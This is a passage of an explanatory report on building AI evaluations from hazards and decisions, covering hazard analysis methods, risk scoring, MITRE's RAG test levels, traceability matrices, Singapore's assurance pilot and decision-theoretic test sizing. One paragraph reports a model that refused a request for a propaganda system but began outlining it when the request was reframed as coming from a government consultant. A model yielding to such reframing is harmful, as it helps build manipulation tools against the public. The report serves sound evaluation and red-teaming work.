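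The result is a Context Brief, which records the stakeholders, the workflow, the constraints, the decisions ahead (such as whether to start a pilot) and what is still uncertain. It also contains an item-construct-indicator mapping, which links each concern to a property and that property to something observable.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with a publicly owned rail operator that has 1,000 employees and wants AI to help it hire rail controllers in 20 regions. The tool ranks applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them. The human resources staff ask whether employees are over-relying on the tool and losing critical skills. That concern is the item, and the construct is over-reliance. Under time pressure, staff may trust the top of the list, although the ranking may not reflect how well an applicant would handle a disruption. A suitable indicator is how often staff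 override the ranking, and in which direction. According to the brief, it is not known whether the operator records overrides, so an evaluator would have to find that out first.

This indicator depends on how people behave at work, so testing the tool alone could not measure it. The example also includes concerns about whether the tool creates extra work, whether it shifts liability to frontline staff, and who benefits from it. A team that looked only for wrong outputs would probably miss all of these. At the discharge hospital, a junior doctor might ask who is to blame for a wrong dose that the assistant wrote and she signed.

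The rail operator is hypothetical. Holmes and colleagues did not trial the process, and they call for tests of it in real organisations with real budgets. They also warn that many organisations lack the skills for it, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Several constructs in the example are one-word labels such as "Productivity", which two evaluators could easily measure in incompatible ways. The process deliberately stops before setting final metrics, so a finished brief can name the decision without specifying the result that would settle it.

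### Starting from what the system can do

The developer of a general-purpose model may not know who the stakeholders are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the system's properties instead. It adapts a technique that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely various sequences of events are to damage a reactor core. Its aspect-oriented hazard analysis takes assessors through a taxonomy of an AI system's "aspects", including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). The taxonomy is meant to keep assessors from going straight to hazards that are already widely discussed.

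The assessor traces causal paths forward from aspects of the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to aspects of the system that could contribute to them. For the discharge assistant, a forward path might start from its access to the whole medical record, which could lead it to mention a psychiatric admission from ten years ago in a letter that the patient's relatives read at home. A backward path might start from an overdose and trace it to the assistant's knowledge of drug names, which could be just good enough for it to replace an unfamiliar brand with a similar-sounding one. For deliberate misuse of very capable models, developers write threat models, which add an attacker to the path.

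Testers can also use the paths to decide where to look. For example, analysts work out the routes by which a system could gain access to sensitive information, and testers find out which of them succeed. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. AI assessors have little of the failure history that nuclear engineers rely on, and they can't divide a neural network into components the way engineers can divide a plant.

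### Incident records

Existing records are an easy source of hazards. A hospital's incident database probably contains dose errors in discharge letters that doctors wrote themselves, and some of the causes, such as a late change of dose, will also apply to the assistant. Evaluators can also use records to find gaps in an analysis. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two hospital teams each analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' findings with the hospital trust's incident reports and showed them to other healthcare professionals. A hospital could do the same with its list of hazards for the assistant, and treat any reported incident that fits none of its scenarios as a sign that the search was too narrow.

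But a new product has no past incidents, and people report only what they notice. If a family doctor renews a prescription at an outdated dose and the patient comes to no harm, the error may never reach a database.

None of the comparisons above sets these four approaches against each other, so the following table is a judgment based on how they work.

| Approach | Most likely to find | Likely to miss | Main cost |
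|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Harm from people and software that each do their part as intended | Whatever lies outside the boundary | Months of part-time work, ideally with an experienced facilitator |
| Context specification | Effects on staff and others, such as lost skills | Technical causes that no stakeholder knows about | Interviews, workshops and usable internal documents |
| Aspect-oriented analysis | Hazards of a model with no fixed use | Details of one workplace, such as when doctors sign | Working through the taxonomy and estimating with little data |
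| Incident records | Causes that have already led to trouble | New hazards and unreported harm | Little, if the organisation already keeps records |

The hospital could sensibly start by reading its own incident reports, then talk to doctors on the ward and in family practice, and then go through the four types of unsafe action for signing and for reviewing. None of this requires a complete STPA. The aspect-oriented approach makes more sense for the company that built the underlying model.

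### Whether different analysts find the same hazards

Evaluators often don't find the hazards that deserve a test. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists subjectivity as a limitation of STPA and of safety analysis in general, because experts' opinions can make results inconsistent or biased. The available evidence suggests that results are only weakly or moderately consistent even when the same person repeats an STPA.

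Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, tested a different method that also looks at whole systems. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses within each group. Experts reviewed the "false alarms", the risks that participants had named but that were not on the reference list, and concluded that some might be credible. If STPA behaves similarly, three people who work separately for a day and then merge their lists should find more hazards than the same three would in a meeting where the senior doctor speaks first. Pooling also makes the list longer, so somebody has to decide what to test first.

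### Ranking the hazards

Most teams rank hazards by likelihood and severity. Hospitals that use FMEA usually add a third factor. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues describe how staff in a Finnish children's department calculated a risk priority number for each failure:

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

A higher detectability score conventionally means the failure is harder to notice. Suppose the discharge hospital scores each factor from 1 to 10. A wrong dose of blood thinner, which can kill a patient, gets 3 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 5 for detectability, for a product of 135. A missing phone number for the ward is only a nuisance, but it gets 9, 3 and 5, so its product is also 135.

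These scores are only rankings. As with toxicity scores, nobody has tied them to amounts of harm, so their product doesn't measure an amount of risk. The product is also sensitive to opinion. If one more colleague persuades the team to raise the occurrence score for wrong doses from 3 to 4, the product rises from 135 to 180.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead, for example one for each order of magnitude, because AI assessors rarely have the data for a precise probability. Bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they can still put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose that hazard A affects 9 in 1,000 letters and adds 90 days in hospital for each patient affected, while hazard B affects 11 in 1,000 and adds 11 days. Both fall in the severity band of 10–100 days, but A falls in the likelihood band of 1–10 per 1,000 and B in the band of 10–100, so B ranks higher. Yet A adds 810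 hospital days per 1,000 letters and B only 121. The hospital can use bands to separate a catastrophe from a nuisance, but it shouldn't rely on them to rank hazards that are close together.

A hazard deserves a test when the hospital doesn't know how often it would occur, and knowing would change whether or how the hospital uses the assistant. The hospital also can't use the ranking alone to choose which hazards to test. For example, if letters go out with old doses because doctors sign before the last ward round, the hospital can change the software without first measuring how often this happens.

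## How does a hazard become a test case?

Before a hazard on a ranked list can be tested, someone has to choose which part of the system to run, what input to give it, who takes part, and which result counts as a failure. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) go through the first of these choices for RAG-LLM systems. Their slides come from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and support the Department of Defense office for developmental testing.

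The product is a retrieval system. When a user asks a question, it searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to answer. The imagined user is an intelligence analyst, although the slides describe her work in business terms. She looks for patterns in competitors' activities, recommends to her supervisor how to respond, and answers urgent questions from senior leaders. The use case is fictional and the slides report no test results, so they illustrate how to plan tests but give no evidence that tests planned this way catch more problems.

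### Six hazard scenarios

Charnetzki and Pomales observe that even specialists struggle to list hazards from scratch, and that long lists overwhelm the managers and users who have to prioritize them. They therefore drew a general model of how people use generative AI, in which a user types a query, the system generates an output, the user acts on it, and harm may follow. Using STPA, they placed known hazards along this path and condensed them into six scenarios that other teams can adapt. AI specialists rate how prevalent each hazard is likely to be for technical reasons, and people who know the work rate how badly it would affect the mission.

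| Hazard scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable quality output goes undetected | High | High |
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| The user can't correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High |
| The user engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
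| The system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt | Low | Low |

Only undetected errors rate high on both counts. The slides don't show how the ratings were derived, but they list questions for the raters, and the likely answers make this rating plausible. One question is whether users will ask for complex reasoning or synthesis, which an analyst needs when she looks for patterns. Others are whether the documents contradict each other and whether the answer requires inference. Press releases and company filings often disagree, and if no single passage contains the answer, the analyst can't check it by looking it up. The last question is how users will judge quality, and senior leaders who need a reply within the hour are unlikely to do that for her.

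Keeping the two ratings separate avoids the false precision of a risk priority number. It also leaves some ties unresolved, because the table doesn't determine whether one low and one high rating outrank two moderate ones.

### Four levels of testing

Charnetzki and Pomales then choose tests at four levels. The model level covers the language model alone. The component level covers search and answer writing separately, and the capability level covers them together. The system level adds the user and the guardrails, such as access controls and output checks. In the table, red teaming means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave, and a model card is a developer's summary of a model and its test results.

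| Hazard scenario | Model | Component | Capability | System with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected poor output | Benchmarks and model cards | Quality of the search, faithfulness of the answer | Correctness and relevance of answers | User testing |
| Malicious use | Benchmarks and model cards | – | Red teaming | Red teaming of guardrails |
| Too much or too little reliance | – | – | – | User testing |
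| Poor output that users can't correct | – | – | – | User testing of corrections and fallbacks |
| Unauthorised use | – | – | Red teaming | Red teaming of guardrails |
| Unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Benchmarks and model cards | – | Red teaming | – |

Undetected poor output is the only scenario with tests at every level. Suppose a competitor announced a second plant in March and cancelled it in August, and the analyst asks about its plans. At the component level, testers check whether the search found the August notice (context recall), how much irrelevant material came with it (context precision), and whether the answer sticks to the passages found (faithfulness). If the search missed the notice, an answer can be faithful and still say that the plant will open. At the capability level, testers find this mistake by comparing the answer with an expert's, and the component tests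 then show that the search caused it. These tests don't show whether the analyst would notice the mistake, which is what the scenario is about.

The arithmetic is simple:

share of answers with an undetected error = share of answers with an error × share of those errors that users miss

Imagine that assistant A makes an error in 4% of its answers and analysts miss 60% of those errors, so 2.4% of its answers contain an undetected error. Assistant B makes an error in 8% of its answers, but analysts miss only 20% of those, which leaves 1.6% with an undetected error. A is therefore more dangerous than B even though it is more accurate. This could easily happen if A's errors are well written and come with a citation, while B's are figures that look odd at a glance.

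A model benchmark can at best inform the first factor, and it does so poorly because its questions are unrelated to the analyst's documents. A capability test on her own documents informs that factor better. This test could be sufficient without involving any users, but only if errors were so rare that the organisation could accept analysts missing every one.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to access the system as users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. It also advises them to isolate the test so that it can't affect live services.

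### A test case for undetected errors

The slides prescribe user testing for the top scenario but don't specify a test. The following invented test case shows one way to do it.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Setting | An analyst has 30 minutes to recommend, in half a page, whether her company should bring forward its own expansion. She can use the assistant and open every source document. |
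| Planted error | The assistant answers that the competitor will open its second plant next spring, and cites the March press release. The August notice that cancels the plant is in the same collection. |
| Participants | 40 analysts who would use the assistant at work and had no part in building or choosing it |
| Measure | The number of recommendations that rely on the plant opening |
| Pass criterion | At most 4 of the 40 |
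| What a pass doesn't show | How often the assistant makes such errors, whether analysts catch errors of other kinds, and whether they still check after a year of good answers |

The testers write the assistant's wrong answer in advance so that every analyst sees the same one. They should base it on a mistake the assistant made in capability testing, because an invented error may be much easier to spot. They should also hide it among nine correct answers to other questions, because analysts who find a mistake in every second answer will start checking everything, which they wouldn't do at work.

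The testers also count how many correct answers the analysts reject, because an analyst who distrusts everything the assistant writes would pass this test but wouldn't use the tool the company bought. That count is relevant to the scenario about relying too much or too little, so one session provides evidence on two rows of the table.

The limit of 4 comes from a comparison group of 40 analysts who searched the same documents without the assistant. Four of them overlooked the cancellation. Deciding whether 40 people are enough requires a separate calculation.

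If the assistant fails, the company might require the vendor to show the date of the newest relevant document beside each answer, and then repeat the test. The repeat test would need a new planted error and preferably new analysts. After the session, the testers have to tell everyone about the cancelled plant, or some participants will return to work believing in it.

### The traceability matrix

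With a dozen hazards and 30 tests, people lose track of which test addresses which hazard. Engineers who build safety-critical software keep a traceability matrix to prevent this. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to trace requirements to test cases and back. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the tracing starts with hazards. Engineers derive safety goals from a hazard analysis, turn the goals into requirements, and trace the requirements to the tests that verify them.

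A small matrix for the hospital's discharge assistant might include a signature check, which tests whether the software cancels a doctor's signature when the prescription chart changes.

| | Trial with ward doctors | Signature check | Medical exam benchmark | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor signs an outdated dose | X | | | |
| Dose changes after the doctor signs | | X | | |
| Assistant replaces a brand with a similar-sounding drug | X | | | |
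| Letter mentions an old psychiatric admission | | | | |
| Doctors lose the habit of checking doses | | | | |
| Decision that the test serves | Pilot, restrict or reject | Whether doctors may sign before the last ward round | Which products reach the trial | None |

The hospital reads along the rows and finds two hazards without a test. It can test for the first with little effort by running records with an old psychiatric admission through the assistant and reading the drafts. It can't test for the second until doctors have used the assistant for about a year.

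Reading down the columns, the hospital finds two tests that aren't linked to a hazard. The exam benchmark still informs a decision, as a rough screen, but the readability score doesn't inform any. Before dropping the score, the hospital should ask who wanted it. Perhaps a family doctor once overlooked a dose change on the third page of a rambling letter, in which case a hazard is missing from the list.

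A filled cell shows only that someone intended the test to address the hazard. The ward trial, for example, uses records with a late change of dose. If none of those patients takes an unfamiliar brand, the trial can't detect a swapped drug, despite the X in the third row. Similarly, if the team testing the analysts' system can't recruit any analysts, it could still run the model, component and capability tests for undetected errors and nearly fill the row without testing whether users detect errors.

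Software can do some of the bookkeeping. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) proposes a graph that links each requirement to a metric, the metric to test cases, and the test cases to their results. A program then combines the results into verdicts and prints the matrix for auditors. The program can quickly find empty cells, but someone who knows about drug names still has to judge the entries in the others.

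Automatically written tests make this harder. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, found that systems which rely entirely on language models to write test cases leave no record of which requirement each case tests. A hospital that asks a chatbot for 200 test cases would have to work out for itself what each one tests. Tools can suggest some kinds of link. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* has a language model check whether two entries in an STPA, such as a hazard and a loss, belong together. Other tools match requirements with tests, but according to *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), they assume that the two share a vocabulary or that a tool can learn the connection from labelled examples. A hazard about a dangerous dose at home and a test called "medication list comparison 7" share almost no words.

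### From benchmarks back to harms

Some evaluators work in the opposite direction, starting with existing tests. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, ran 18 models on 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks. They assigned each benchmark to one or more harms, and each harm to one of the four large risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They used harms as an intermediate layer because the legal categories are broad and benchmarks measure narrow behaviour. On their public dashboard, anyone can trace a model's grade, from F− to A+, back to the benchmarks behind it.

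The team added some context that the benchmarks lacked. It reworded each item, changed its tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider. It also placed the item in a simulated job with instructions, documents and pressure to finish the task. One item asks for an AI system that spreads propaganda to set men and women against each other. Llama 4 Maverick refused the plain request, but began to outline the system when a supposed government consultant made the same request with meeting notes attached.

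The setting affected models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score fell from 72 on the original items to 52 in the simulated jobs, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 87 to 93. The dashboard can also score a model on only its worst response to each item, which lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is expected because the lowest of several varying results is always below their average.

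Changing an item can change what it tests. One person, who did not know how the models had scored, compared 96 of the altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The figure was 67% for manipulation items, and half of the sampled items that the team had only reworded no longer tested the same thing. A matrix linking harms to test items would not show these differences, because it would mark every item with an X.

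Users of the dashboard can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a capability index and w is a weight between 0 and 1. For example, suppose one invented model has a safety score of 80 and a capability index of 50, and a weaker one has 70 and 20. At w = 0, the first model scores 80 and the weaker one 70. At w = 0.5, the first scores √(80 × 50) ≈ 63 and the weaker one √(70 × 80) ≈ 75. The slider shows an assumption that most leaderboards leave unstated, but a buyer who hasn't chosen a weight beforehand can move it until their preferred model ranks first.

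The reverse route is quick and allows comparisons among many models, but it leaves out of the score any harm that has no benchmark. Judging by the earlier count of public benchmark questions, several of the gravest harms seem to have almost none. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge the uneven coverage and don't consider their mapping definitive. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. The dashboard would give the hospital another test result that isn't linked to any of the hazards it has identified.

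### Singapore's pilot and starter kit

Singapore has tried the forward route on real products. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations let 16 specialist firms test their AI applications. The foundation, which belongs to a government agency called the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), required the applications to be live or about to go live. The firms had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. The products included an airport's chatbot, an email-writing tool for a bank's advisers, a tool that screens job candidates and an assistant for investigating money laundering.

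Each organisation began by choosing the risks that mattered most to it, in one of two ways. Standard Chartered and its tester, PwC, started from a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated each for the bank's application. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, started from what its clients and their customers would object to. Its tester wrote attacks to check whether the chatbot would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia. The foundation considers the second way faster, but warns that an organisation may have to justify its choices afterwards. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, for 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, with nine each. Some priority risks went untested for lack of time.

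Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Only five used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. Nine used data specific to the application, ten simulated unusual situations, and seven tried adversarial attacks. Most used only a few hundred test cases.

The testers also learned not to assume what a metric measures from its name. A "faithfulness" score may measure whether the source supports every statement in an answer, or only whether the source contradicts any of them. Suppose the analyst's assistant adds that the competitor's plant will employ 400 people, a figure that appears in no document. The answer fails the first test and passes the second, yet both tests would occupy the same cell of a matrix.

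Changi General Hospital's application reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, summarises them, and recommends when the patient should come back. The hospital wanted to eventually use it without a person checking every summary. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the tester ran about 100 old reports through it and compared eight extracted facts, such as the number of polyps, with those specialists had recorded, while a separate test compared the recommendations. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though the facts were wrong. This can happen when several findings point to the same follow-up interval, so a miscount doesn't change one patient's recommendation but could change another's. A test of the recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes.

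The pilot's test results are confidential, and IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for any of them. The pilot is therefore evidence about how firms design tests, but not about how safe the applications were or whether anyone changed them. According to the OECD, a permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025.

IMDA used the pilot's lessons in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. An organisation chooses among them by listing the common ways people will use the application and asking which risks apply to each. A medical chatbot that summarises patient histories might omit a condition or invent one. If it also advises how urgently patients need care, it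 might systematically recommend less care for some groups. The kit names no standard benchmark for bias or data leaks, because what counts as a failure depends too much on the application.

The kit tells organisations to set a threshold before testing, so that nobody adjusts it to suit the results. For known examples of illegal content the threshold is zero failures, and elsewhere it can be the performance of the people who do the job now. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses. On its full set of 1,600 prompts, that would allow 80 unsafe responses, so a single failure on a high-stakes topic requires investigation whatever the total. Organisations may lower a threshold after the test if they can justify it, such as by pointing to a later safeguard. That is sensible, but a team under pressure to launch could use the same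 argument to excuse a bad result.

IMDA's kit recommends testing the application's output first and then its components, which correspond to two of the four levels in the MITRE slides. User testing is optional. Yet the kit also treats meaningful human oversight as a reason to rate a risk as less likely. A hospital that followed it could rate undetected dose errors as unlikely because a doctor reads every letter, without ever testing whether the doctor notices the errors.

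## How is a test plan built backwards from a decision?

A planner who starts from the decision can drop the tests that wouldn't affect it and work out how many cases the others need. Teams that start from hazards can easily end up with more tests than they can run, as happened in Singapore's pilot. The US Department of Defense requires its weapons programmes to start from the decision, using a set of tables called the Integrated Decision Support Key (IDSK).

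### The Integrated Decision Support Key

The IDSK starts from decisions, whereas a traceability matrix starts from hazards. According to Beers (2024), in *Decision-Supporting Capability Evaluation throughout the Capability Development Lifecycle*, planners first define the decision, then the capabilities they have to evaluate to inform it, and only then the tests, simulations or exercises that will supply the data. The hardest step, in her view, is the first, in which planners establish what the decision is, when someone has to make it, and what that person most needs to know.

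Starting from the decision matters because data are often lost for good if nobody asks for them in advance. Developers frequently try out prototypes in large military exercises, which are mainly meant to train forces, not to collect data on one device. If the developers have already agreed with the future users what evidence would justify adopting the prototype, they can ask the exercise planners to record it.

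The tables hold a record for each decision. Anyanhun and Arndt (2024), in *Model-Based Integrated Decision Support Key*, list the main fields. The hospital could fill them in for the discharge assistant like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision question | Should two adult wards start using the assistant? |
| Possible outcomes | Deploy or reject |
| Confidence required | 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of signed letters contain a serious error |
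| Data required | Number of signed letters with a dangerous wrong dose |
| Data source | Trial with ward doctors |
| Date needed | 1 March, two weeks before the vendor's offer expires |

The last row alone can rule out a test, since a trial whose results arrive in April can't inform a decision made in March. *Model-Based Decision Support using Test and Evaluation* (Arndt, Anyanhun and Werner, 2024) adds fields for the operational and technical requirements behind each decision and for when in the system's life the decision is made.

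Anyanhun and Arndt also sort decisions into five standard classes, so that programmes record the same kind of decision in the same way. Their examples are military, so the hospital questions below are invented.

| Class | Decisions about | A hospital's version |
|---|---|---|
| I | Critical technical requirements | Can the assistant read the current prescription chart? |
| II | Programme milestones and technical reviews | Is it ready for a trial with doctors? |
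| III | Performance of critical subsystems and maturity of the technology | Does its search reliably find the latest dose? |
| IV | Major performance characteristics in operation | How many dangerous errors remain when doctors sign? |
| V | Programme management and business | Should the hospital pay for a second year? |

The fields leave out the decision rule, although a requirement linked to the decision may contain a threshold.

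The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why planners have to be selective when testing AI. Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input. Developers also change the systems quickly. These problems make it harder to generalise from particular tests to an engineering or purchasing decision. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, when they can still influence the requirements and the plan for how people will use the system. It extends the IDSK to the periods before and after a formal purchasing programme, and it recommends supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs of a system's properties. This first edition leaves the emerging problems of testing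 generative AI to later editions, so it would give the discharge hospital only general help.

It isn't known whether the IDSK has improved any decisions. Anyanhun and Arndt demonstrate their version on an imaginary electronic warfare system, Arndt and colleagues use an imaginary missile, and Beers's tables are notional. None of the three compares programmes with and without the IDSK or describes a decision that it changed. The Pentagon's operational test office paid for Anyanhun and Arndt's research, and its chief scientist is the third author of the missile example, so the enthusiasm in these two works isn't independent evidence.

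Anyanhun and Arndt propose replacing the IDSK's spreadsheets with a digital model that draws data from a programme's other models. They concede that its complexity could be a problem and that the department lacks people with the skills to build and maintain it. A hospital with one decision to make can use a spreadsheet instead.

The surrounding policies may also change. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that the department update its test policies. One recommendation is for testers to plan in repeated rounds with digital models. The department agreed, and GAO reports that as of March 2026 it planned to finish the revisions by the end of the year. Getting the right people to take part may be harder. In a review of Navy testing, GAO recommended that warfighting organisations be consistently represented in test planning, and the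 Navy did not agree.

### What a test is worth

The IDSK links data to a decision but does not show how much the data are worth. Decision theorists call that worth the value of information. They calculate it by taking the expected value of deciding with the data and subtracting the expected value of the best decision without them. An expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

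Suppose the hospital will either deploy the assistant or reject it. For patients with a late change of dose, its audit found serious errors in 2% of signed letters without an assistant. The hospital thinks that with the assistant this rate would be either 0.5%, with probability 0.7, or 5%, with probability 0.3. It scores outcomes in points, with 0 for carrying on as it does now. Deploying a low-error assistant is worth +100 because it saves time and prevents some wrong doses. Deploying a high-error one is worth −400, mostly because of harm to patients.

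Without a test, the expected value of deploying is:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50

Rejection is worth 0, so the hospital should reject, even though the assistant is probably good.

Now suppose it can run a trial of 60 independent letters and deploy only if none contains a serious error. A low-error assistant passes with probability 0.995^60, or about 0.740. A high-error one passes with probability 0.95^60, or about 0.046. If the assistant fails, the hospital rejects it and gets 0. The expected value of this plan is:

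0.7 × 0.740 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.046 × 400 ≈ 46

Since the best choice without the trial was worth 0, the trial is worth about 46 points. If the time the doctors and pharmacist would spend on the trial is worth more than that, the hospital should reject the assistant without testing it.

The same calculation works for other trials.

| Trial | Errors allowed | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| 11 letters | None | 0 |
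| 60 letters | None | 46 |
| 200 letters | None | 26 |
| 200 letters | Up to 3 | 68 |
| Certain knowledge of the error rate | – | 70 |

The trial with 11 letters can't change this decision. A high-error assistant would pass it more than half the time, so rejection would still be the better choice after a clean result, and the hospital can skip the trial and spare the doctors' time. Even a perfectly designed trial couldn't change the decision if the hospital had already signed a binding contract to deploy. Either trial might still inform a different decision, such as what to train the doctors to look for.

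Testing more letters helps only if the hospital also changes its acceptance rule. A low-error assistant will probably make at least one serious error in 200 letters, so a hospital that allows none will usually reject a good product. If it allows up to three, the larger trial is worth close to 70 points, which is the value of certain knowledge and the most that any trial of this assistant could be worth.

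### How the costs set the threshold

A wrong pass means deploying a high-error assistant, which costs the hospital 400 points. A wrong fail means rejecting a low-error one and missing out on 100 points. The hospital should deploy when the probability of a high-error assistant, given the test result, is below:

cost of a wrong fail ÷ (cost of a wrong fail + cost of a wrong pass) = 100 ÷ 500 = 20%

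It can work out that probability for each possible result by comparing how often the two kinds of assistant would produce it.

| Serious errors in 60 letters | Probability of a high-error assistant | Wrong pass costs 300 (limit 25%) | Wrong pass costs 400 (limit 20%) | Wrong pass costs 4,000 (limit 2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | Deploy | Deploy | Reject |
| 1 | 22% | Deploy | Reject | Reject |
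| 2 | 75% | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The results are the same in all three columns, but the decisions differ because the costs do. A hospital that expects a wrong pass to cost 300 can accept one error. If it expects a cost of 4,000, even an error-free trial of 60 letters is too small.

Some harms are so serious that people refuse to put a price on them. The hospital can still choose a limit directly, for instance by refusing to deploy if there is more than a 1% chance that the assistant is the high-error kind. That limit treats a wrong pass as 99 times as bad as a wrong fail. Working out this ratio is a good check on whether the people setting the limit mean it. Developers of the most capable models face the same question when they set capability thresholds.

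The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar point about the choice of metric, using the example of software that screens job applicants. A company worried about missing strong candidates should prioritize recall, the share of strong candidates that the software picks out, while one worried about wasted interviews should prefer precision, the share of those picked out who are strong. Two companies could therefore get identical test results for the same software and reasonably disagree about buying it.

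### When the numbers are guesses

The probability of 0.3 and the loss of 400 are guesses, so the answer of 46 points is only approximate. But the hospital only has to choose between deploying and rejecting, and it can check how far each guess would have to move before that choice changed. The table shows this for the trial of 60 letters, changing one guess at a time.

| Guess | Value used | One error becomes acceptable if it is | A clean trial stops being enough if it is |
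|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high-error assistant | 0.3 | Below 0.28 | Above 0.80 |
| Gain from a low-error assistant | 100 | Above 112 | Below 11 |
| Loss from a high-error assistant | 400 | Below 358 | Above about 3,750 |
| Error rate of a high-error assistant | 5% | Above 5.3% | Below 1.4% |

The decision to deploy after a clean trial would stay the same even if the loss were nine times as large, but a small change in any one guess would reverse the decision to reject after a single error. With these numbers, the second decision makes little difference, because allowing one error lowers the value of the plan only from 46 points to about 44. The hospital should still decide in advance whether to allow one.

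In the last row, a worse high-error assistant makes one error more acceptable. An assistant with errors in, say, 8% of letters would usually make several in 60, so a single error would suggest that the assistant was the low-error kind. At the other end, a high-error assistant with a rate of 1% would more often than not make no errors in 60 letters, so a clean trial would prove little. The table holds the loss at 400, although in practice an assistant that made fewer errors would also do less harm.

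Without a trial, the decision would change from reject to deploy if the probability of a high-error assistant fell below 0.20, the gain rose above 171 or the loss fell below 233. These thresholds are close enough to the original guesses that a confident supporter might want to deploy untested. If the supporter puts the probability at 0.15 and an opponent puts it at 0.6, both should still deploy after a clean trial and reject after two errors. They would disagree only if exactly one letter failed, so they don't have to agree on a probability before running the trial.

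Changing one guess at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. After a clean trial, the hospital should still deploy if it changes only the probability to 0.6 or only the loss to 2,000. But if both are true, it should reject even after a clean trial. The hospital should also try the most pessimistic combination that someone in the room believes. If no plausible combination changes the choice, the hospital can stop arguing about the numbers. If several do, it knows what to research first, such as how often family doctors catch a wrong dose before the patient takes it.

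### How many clean cases are enough

The hospital's IDSK entry asks for 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of letters contain a serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent letters with no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 60 clean letters, the bound is about 5%, so the trial just satisfies the entry. It doesn't show that the assistant's error rate is 0.5%, or that it is better than the doctors' 2%. The hospital would need about 150 letters, all clean, to exclude a rate of 2% or more.

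A vendor who claims fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 letters needs about 3,000 test letters without a serious error to support the claim. At ten minutes a letter, that takes 500 hours of doctors' time. If one letter fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Even an assistant with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 letters, so a good product can fail a test that allows no errors. This problem is common with rare harms and is one reason to prefer a safeguard that testers can check directly, such as having the software cancel a signature when the chart changes.

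The medical director's original rule, to start a pilot if at most 2 in 100 letters fail, needs a different calculation because it allows some failures. The table shows how often the rule leads to the wrong decision for an assistant that matches the doctors' rate of 2% and for one with twice that rate.

| Trial and pass mark | A 2% assistant wrongly fails | A 4% assistant wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
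| 100 letters, at most 2 errors | 32% | 23% |
| 400 letters, at most 8 errors | 41% | 2% |
| 400 letters, at most 12 errors | 6% | 19% |

The larger trial is much better at rejecting the worse assistant. But with the pass mark at 2%, an assistant exactly as good as the doctors will fail about two times in five, because its average result is the same as the pass mark. The hospital can raise the pass mark to 12, which would allow more wrong passes, or test more letters, which would reduce both errors. The analysts' test in the previous section is small by this standard. With a limit of 4 in 40, a group whose true rate of missed errors was 20%, twice the limit, would pass about 8% of the time, and a group at exactly 10% would fail 37% of the time.

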